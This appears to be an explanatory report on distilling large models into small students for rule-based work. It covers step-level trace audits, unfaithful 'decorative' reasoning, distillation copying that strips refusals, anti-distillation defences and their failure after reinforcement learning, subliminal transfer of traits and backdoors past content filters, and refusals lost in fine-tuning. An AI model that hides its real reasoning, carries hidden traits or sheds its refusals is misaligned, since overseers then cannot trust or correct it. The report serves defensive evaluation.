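A judge can only decide whether a step follows from the rules if it can identify which rule the step applies. In *CausalOPD*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) therefore gave each step of the student's output separate fields for the facts, the rule and the conclusion. They trained 8-billion-parameter students to find faults in building ventilation systems, diagnose respiratory disease and reason through insider-trading cases.

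During training, a large model uses a set of written domain rules to label each of the student's steps verified, violated or unresolved. The student keeps the steps before the first violation, and reinforcement learning trains it to rewrite the rest. This targets the original mistake rather than the later steps, which may follow logically from it.

The table averages the three jobs. The last column gives the share of correct conclusions whose trace broke at least one rule.

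| Model | Correct conclusion | Every step verified | Correct conclusion, broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 37.6% | 26.3% | Not published |
| Imitating the teacher's traces | 68.2% | 52.6% | 19.1% |
| Learning from corrected versions of its own traces | 72.9% | 59.7% | 15.7% |
| Correcting from the first wrong step | 88.6% | 83.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 87.3% | 71.4% | Not published |

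After models were trained by ordinary imitation, almost one in five of their correct conclusions relied on a broken rule. Three human raters agreed with the automatic verdicts on about 91% to 92% of 150 traces from each task, so the differences between training methods are probably real.

The lead over Claude is less meaningful because a trace failed if it left out a required field, and the students had trained on that format while Claude had only a prompt. Claude also reached the correct conclusion more often on the 278 insider-trading cases (90.3% compared with 88.1%). The method needs a carefully written set of rules for each job, but an organisation with a rulebook already has most of that material.

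### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

Even a trace whose steps are all true and valid may have nothing to do with the answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) gave an early reason to doubt the connection in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They trained three student models, each with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, on common-sense questions, with a larger model's reasoning placed either before or after the answer. They then shuffled the words of the reasoning into nonsense. The table shows accuracy on one of the question sets.

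| Training data | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 67.2% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled reasoning, then answer | 34.6% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then shuffled reasoning | 69.6% | 71.1% |

Students did best when the answer came before the reasoning, so they could not have been using the written reasoning to reach it. They kept nearly all of the gain even when that reasoning was gibberish, and about 15 key words from each explanation worked as well as the whole explanation. Higher accuracy after training on traces therefore doesn't prove that a student has learned to reason. However, shuffling the reasoning badly hurt accuracy when it came before the answer, which is where most later work puts it.

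#### Editing the case and the trace

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions using 30 kinds of edit. Some edits change the question, for example by altering the patient's age or replacing "mild" with "severe", and the model then answers the new version from scratch. Asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still discussed the acute illness in its new trace and gave the same answer.

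For each edited question, they recorded whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer changed. The chain-decoupling rate is their term for the share of cases where neither happened. The table shows plain Llama 3.1 8B, two reasoning models built on it by distillation, and the average of the 11 models whose traces they could read.

| Model | Mentioned, answer kept | Mentioned, answer changed | Not mentioned, answer kept | Not mentioned, answer changed |
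|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 3.7% | 71.9% | 11.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 3.6% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.9% | 7.5% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Average of 11 models | 7.6% | 2.9% | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Most of the large apparent lead that DeepSeek's distilled model has on the chain-decoupling rate (the third column of figures) comes from cases where the answer changed and the trace gave no sign of why (the last column). The model mentioned the edit in only 13.4% of cases, slightly less often than plain Llama. The researchers detected mentions by matching words, which misses paraphrases. When a model judged the traces by meaning, the rates were 77.7% for Llama, 70.9% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 48.4% for DeepSeek's model.

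A high chain-decoupling rate is not necessarily a fault. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually right. A doctor might also leave out a detail that makes no difference. One of the clinicians considered 27% of the edited questions medically invalid, which makes it even less clear what a good trace would look like.

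The other edits give stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues cut traces short, deleted or reordered steps and changed numbers, then had each model continue from the damaged trace. On average, accuracy rose slightly, by 1.2 points for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 0.5 for DeepSeek's model. The models could still read the question and may have worked out the answer afresh, but the original steps were evidently not essential.

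Reasoning that does not drive the answer has been called "decorative". This is a weaker criticism than calling it misleading, because a decorative trace can still help a reader check a decision.

In a related test from their medical audit, Jiang and colleagues stopped each trace after every step and measured the probability the student gave each option. Before writing any reasoning, the untrained student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, and the trained student gave it 0.64. Distillation seems to have made the student commit slightly later, but both versions usually favoured their final answer from the start.

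A model can often answer these exam questions from memory, and the results may not carry over to a case that requires combining several rules. Reasoning improved accuracy on longer policies in the safety-classifier experiments, but LeanGuard showed that it did not improve simple judgements of harm.

#### Holding on to the old answer

The test is cleaner when the facts or rules are in the prompt, because the tester can make an edit that definitely changes the correct answer. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Yale (2026) did this with questions about scientific papers. They changed one crucial fact in each paper, updated every mention of it, and asked the same question again. The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

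The "Repeated the old answer" column gives the share of questions on which the model's answer stayed the same after the edit, counting only questions it had answered correctly from the original paper.

| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Repeated the old answer | Claims supported by the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
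| Imitating correct traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

In the first four rows, each gain on the original papers comes with a loss on the edited ones. On-policy distillation scores best on the usual test and worst on all the others. The effect was strongest on questions where the untrained student already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. A student model trained on tax rules with the $10,000 home limit is likely to have the same weakness if its prompt later gives an amended limit.

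The last row shows a partial remedy. The student trains on two versions of each paper that support different answers, so a memorised answer must be wrong for one of them. This recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on edited papers and lowered accuracy on the originals by half a point. Giving the teacher the crucial passage during training worked better, raising accuracy to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the edited ones. For a rulebook, the equivalent would be to show the teacher the exact provision that decides each case.

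### Checks to run on a student

An organisation can run versions of these tests without a research team. They work best on a few hundred cases that were not used in training.

#### Judging a sample of steps blind

The tester samples steps from traces the student produced before and after training, mixes them and hides which set each came from. For each step, a reviewer who knows the rules sees the case, the relevant provisions and the preceding steps, and judges whether the step is true and whether it follows. It also helps to ask once about each trace whether it omits an applicable exception.

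With 150 steps from each version, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a rise from 23% to 36%, like the one the clinicians found, is just large enough to rule out chance. Detecting a 5-point rise takes about 600 steps from each version. Taking only one or two steps per case keeps a single misread case from dominating the sample.

A model can judge thousands of steps cheaply, and a small expert sample can then correct its rate. If the model flags a share f of the steps, the corrected rate is

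f × (share of flagged steps that experts confirm) + (1 − f) × (share of unflagged steps that experts find wrong)

If the judge model flags 40% of steps, and the experts confirm 60% of the flagged steps they check and find errors in 10% of the unflagged ones, the corrected error rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. The tester should make this correction separately for each version of the student, because the judge may be harsher on one style of writing than another.

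#### Changing one condition or one rule

Suppose the 45-year-old woman withdraws $15,000 and spends it all on her first home within 120 days. She owes 10% of the $5,000 above the limit, or $500. Each row below changes one of these facts.

| Change | Correct tax | What the new trace should contain |
|---|---|---|
| She has a different name | $500 | The same reasoning |
| She is 60 | $0 | The tax does not apply at her age |
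| She sold her previous home last year | $1,500 | She is not a first-time buyer |
| She bought the home after 150 days | $1,500 | She missed the deadline |
| She spent $5,000 of the money on that year's tuition | $0 | Two exceptions apply |
| The prompt says Congress has raised the limit to $20,000 | $0 | The new limit |

An expert or a program can supply the correct answer for every row, whereas it is unclear what should happen in the medical edits. A useful score is the share of pairs in which the student gets both the original and the changed case right, as in the tests of MedGuideX with altered guideline cases. The set should also include changes that don't affect the answer, because otherwise a student could do well by changing its answer after every edit. The last row is a fair test only if the student is meant to take rules from its prompt.

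A right answer with an unchanged trace is a warning sign. If the student correctly answers $0 for the woman of 60 but still writes about the home limit in its trace, the trace is not a reliable explanation of its decision.

The tester can also edit the trace. If the student wrote that the woman is under 59½, the tester changes this to "over 59½" and lets the student continue. If the answer is still $500, the student either corrected the error or didn't use the edited sentence, and the rest of the trace will often show which.

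#### Comparing the model before and after distillation

A step-error rate of 35% is hard to interpret by itself because judges differ so much. Comparing it with the untrained model's rate is more informative, provided that both versions answer the same cases with the same prompt and that the tester uses the same judge and the same rule for splitting traces into steps. The tester should therefore save the untrained model's traces before training starts.

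A second student trained on the same cases without traces is a good control. If it is as accurate as the first, the traces add only an explanation, and the step-error rate shows whether that explanation is accurate enough to be useful.

If accuracy has risen but the steps have got worse, the trainer can first remove any traces that the teacher wrote while it could see the answer, then add pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. A larger student may also help, since the damage in the medical study was smaller at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The student's reasoning is easier to check if it writes a program for each case, but the Prolog experiments suggest that this can reduce accuracy somewhat. Until the steps improve, the organisation can use the answers, but it should not show the traces to reviewers as the reasons for a decision or train another model on them.

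## Capabilities and traits that pass from large models to small ones

A company that rents out a large model can see what customers do with it, block some requests and close accounts. It has none of these controls over a small model that someone trains on the large model's outputs and puts online. Anyone can download the small model, run it in private and train it further, and nobody can recall it.

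That independence attracts hospitals and tax offices, and it does little harm if the student can only apply a scoring guideline. But the same training methods can teach a small model to find flaws in software, which attackers would like to do cheaply and unobserved.

Distillation is ordinary practice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that some companies, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it. The dispute is about copying without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns that copied capabilities may come without the matching safety measures. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher on the open Olmo models writes that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that using closed models this way has always been a grey area.

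### Why OpenAI protects exact reasoning traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats unauthorised copying of its models as a safety problem. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both defenders and attackers, and one that helps with biology research could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but a student model may learn their abilities without learning to refuse.

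OpenAI is most protective of the reasoning trace, which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes as the model's internal record for working through a task. The trace includes steps that the final answer leaves out, so it makes better training material than the answer does. Users see only a summary of the trace.

OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model to compare learning from reasoning summaries with learning from exact traces. One student trained on summaries of a large Astra-class model's reasoning during programming and defensive security work, and the other trained on the exact traces. Both then had a little reinforcement learning. The scores below, in per cent, come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), and are for students that could use about 520,000 reasoning tokens. ExploitBench measures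 how far a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as those in web browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests security skills.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

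The teacher did only authorised, defensive work, but the student trained on its exact traces was better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI concludes that a large enough collection of traces teaches skills beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the traces therefore limits what a copier can gain.

The result varied. With only about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens, as one Llama student did in the Compress-Distill experiments.

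Much of the gain also came from reinforcement learning, which took the summary-trained student from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, a much bigger jump than the remaining gap between the students. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that students without the full hidden traces ended up improving as much as students that had them. OpenAI's figures still show a gap of 8 to 10 points after light training, so the two results may differ partly because of how much training followed. Either way, hiding the exact traces seems to slow copying more than it prevents it.

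OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and it ran the test itself on one starting model, although it plans to try others. The scores measure only ability, so they don't show whether either student had lost the teacher's refusals, which is the other half of the safety argument.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on the day of the report. They forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to write training data, grade answers or select examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. It is unclear whether a student that only applies one rulebook counts as a replacement, so it would be best to check with OpenAI before collecting 10,000 traces. Open models, whose traces are visible, avoid this problem as teachers if their licences allow distillation.

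### What traces gave a 3-billion-parameter student

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small model gains from a commercial teacher. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on about 5,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and, separately, on 5,000 harder problems from MATH. Some students trained on questions and answers alone, while others also got a commercial model's reasoning, in the summarised form that providers show to users. The last row gives the result for students trained on the full reasoning traces of an open 7-billion-parameter teacher.

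| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 57% | 15.17% |

The untrained Llama's score of 0.76% on GSM8K is suspiciously low. In the study by Zhuang and colleagues, an untrained Qwen model a sixth of the size scored 45.5%. Llama was probably failing to write out its working or to give its answer in the expected form, and it learned to do both from the traces, so some of the 50-point gain is ability it already had but could not show.

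On the harder problems, training on traces added only 1 to 5 points to what training on answers alone achieved. The open teacher solved 61.8% of the MATH problems and its student solved 15.2%, so most of the ability did not transfer. The student did about as well with the open teacher as with the commercial ones, which suggests that the limit lay in the student and its training. Models of this size can do better, since VibeThinker-3B solves competition problems after far more elaborate training.

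This suggests that only a few thousand traces can teach a small model the form of rulebook reasoning. For example, it can learn to state the condition, check it and then conclude. It may not learn from them how to handle a hard combination of exceptions.

#### Degrading the teacher's output

Providers could also let users see the reasoning but make it less useful for training. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Antidistillation sampling, an earlier method, steers the teacher away from text that would help a student most. Their own method, Product of Experts, mixes the teacher's probabilities for the next word with those of a small stand-in model:

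released probability ∝ T^(1 − γ) × S^γ

Here T is the teacher's probability, S is the small stand-in model's, and γ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the next step is to either check whether the woman with the $8,000 sold a house recently or skip the check. The teacher gives the check a probability of 0.9, and the stand-in gives it 0.1. With γ at 0.65, the setting used on GSM8K, the released model makes the check only 34% of the time. To hide the teacher's advantage, the defence removes some of it, and in a rulebook that advantage probably lies in handling the exceptions.

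The table shows the cost on GSM8K. In the last column, the student gave more weight to the traces that seemed most useful.

| Teacher's output | Teacher's accuracy | Time to generate | Student, all traces equal | Student, useful traces weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.2% | 1× | about 57% | 56.7% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 2.9× | 34% | 51.5% |
| Product of Experts | 81.6% | 1.6× | 39% | 49.5% |

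When the student learns selectively, the defences lower accuracy by 5 to 6 points for the provider's own customers and by only 5 to 7 points for the copier. Few providers would accept that trade-off, which helps explain why they hide the reasoning instead.

### Checking a model whose reasoning is hidden

Hiding reasoning also harms honest users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents that run for a long time on their own. The reasoning is not always reliable, but it is often the earliest sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a user may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted something.

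OpenAI says that users still get a summary, and that exact traces carry skills too dangerous to hand out in bulk. It also trains its models to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Under the new protections, when a developer's software changes the earlier part of a conversation, the model discards the reasoning that followed and has to think again, which takes more time and money and can lower the quality of the answer. Anthropic put similar protections in place in October and says they stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for the requests it stops. OpenAI's report does not include a comparable rate.

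O'Shei's objection is strongest for long agent tasks, where a warning in the reasoning leaves time to intervene. It is weaker for a single decision under a statute, because an organisation can ask the model to name the provisions it applied and check that explanation against the law. The earlier tests of edited traces also give some reason to doubt that the full trace would be a more accurate record. But an organisation can't use a summary to measure how often the reasoning steps are wrong, because the summary may leave out a false step. An organisation that needs to audit every step has a good reason to run an open model or its own student model.

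### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody intended to teach, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Students trained only on these numbers sometimes began to name cats as their favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, so small models can show it too.

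Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Training the teacher to love cats shifts its parameters, which slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. Learning to reproduce those numbers shifts the student's parameters in a similar direction, so the student also comes to love cats. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different starting parameters.

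#### The conditions it needs

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that condition on families of very small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and measured how likely each was to name the biased teacher's favourite animal. The table gives the share of students that beat every control, and the median rise in probability among those students.

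| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
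| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect is usually tiny. The medians in the lower rows overstate the effect because they exclude the large majority of students, which did not beat every control.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all of a model's parameters. Their results also differ from earlier work on which features of the number lists carry the teacher's preference. They replaced every number in the lists with a random draw, keeping only how often the biased teacher had used each number at the start of a list. These scrambled lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Earlier studies found that related changes to lists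 from instruction-tuned models mostly stopped the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites follow-up work that traces the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different things. Leaving those positions out of training mostly stops the transfer. The paper also cites studies in which abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) passed to the student in the same way. It cautions that the experiments with favourite animals can't show whether the student took on the teacher's liking for the animal or just the idea of it.

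#### What it means for training on rules

Every filter described earlier checks the meaning of a trace: whether the answer is right, whether each step is true, and whether each step follows from the rule. A trait carried by word choice would get through all of them. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a trait transferred to the student model even when the researchers left the word for that trait out of the loss, and it escaped one kind of automatic screening.

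Traits also transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the training text, because the teacher's probabilities carry the trait. Tang and colleagues screened the text for the animal and related words and still found transfer, after less training than the number lists needed. Reusing a few hundred texts many times produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000 texts. When they also removed the animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not reach zero when the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

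Most organisations will pair a large teacher with a different small student, and the risk of traits passing between them through meaningless data such as numbers seems low. But reasoning traces are prose, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. The riskiest set-up is a teacher that is a copy of the student with a rulebook in its prompt, because the two models are otherwise identical. The training is meant to transfer the rulebook, but the student will probably absorb the rest of the prompt as well, so a trainer should remove any instruction that the finished model is not supposed to follow.

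### A censored teacher and an uncensored student

CTGT, a company that sells AI to financial firms, tested in a more realistic setting whether a student model inherits its teacher's traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a Chinese model that avoids or softens subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

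They then asked the models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models from four American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The gap between the two scores distinguishes models that avoid subjects sensitive in China from those that are cautious about everything. The table covers the 76 pairs on core political subjects.

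| Model | Sensitive question | Matching question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| gpt-oss-120b taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

The student got better at finance and stayed as open about China as before. The other 76 pairs covered politically significant economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan province. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher had a gap of 32 points, while the three gpt-oss-120b versions had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

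This result is reassuring for a bank that wants to use a Chinese teacher, but it doesn't contradict the work on subliminal learning. The teacher and student came from different developers, and that work also finds little transfer in such cases. The training examples were about finance, so the student had no censored answers to imitate. The student was also a large model.

CTGT made the model in the last row of the table by giving gpt-oss-120b hints about its own mistakes and training it on its own corrected answers. That model did as well on finance as the one DeepSeek taught, so DeepSeek may have contributed little that the student couldn't work out alone. A stronger test would use a student from the DeepSeek family, or training examples that include some questions about China. CTGT has an interest in the result, though it has published its questions and scoring code for others to check.

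### Whether refusals survive fine-tuning

A small model can also lose good behaviour during fine-tuning, even if the teacher and the data are harmless. According to Thinking Machines Lab, early training gives a model general knowledge and language, and a later stage, post-training, brings out particular behaviour such as following instructions. Developers also teach refusals mostly in post-training. Fine-tuning on a rulebook comes afterwards and can overwrite these behaviours.

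The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and answers. The model became more willing to answer harmful requests, even though the data contained nothing harmful. That model is old, and there is little evidence about students that learn from rules. But training on narrow data has also made small models worse at following instructions and stopped some from writing out their reasoning, so students that learn from rules could plausibly lose some of their refusals too.

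On-policy distillation from the original model restored most of the lost instruction-following. It could probably restore refusals too, if the student's prompts include dangerous requests that the original refuses. Trainers can also teach a student safety rules directly. Yang and colleagues distilled a rule about refusing harmful requests in much the same way as a new arithmetic operation.

A simple safety check is to give the model the same 300 harmful requests before and after training. A rise in harmful answers from 2% to 6% would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test should also include some harmless requests that sound alarming, because a student that refuses a question about a fatal dose may be useless to a hospital. The result matters less for a student that turns a form into a tax amount, which receives few dangerous requests, than for one that chats with patients, which will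 receive some. A separate guard model can screen the patient conversations cheaply.

None of this stops someone who wants a harmful model, because anyone who downloads a student can fine-tune its refusals away. Refusals in an open model therefore mainly protect against careless use. Protection against deliberate misuse depends on which skills the trainer puts into the student before releasing it.
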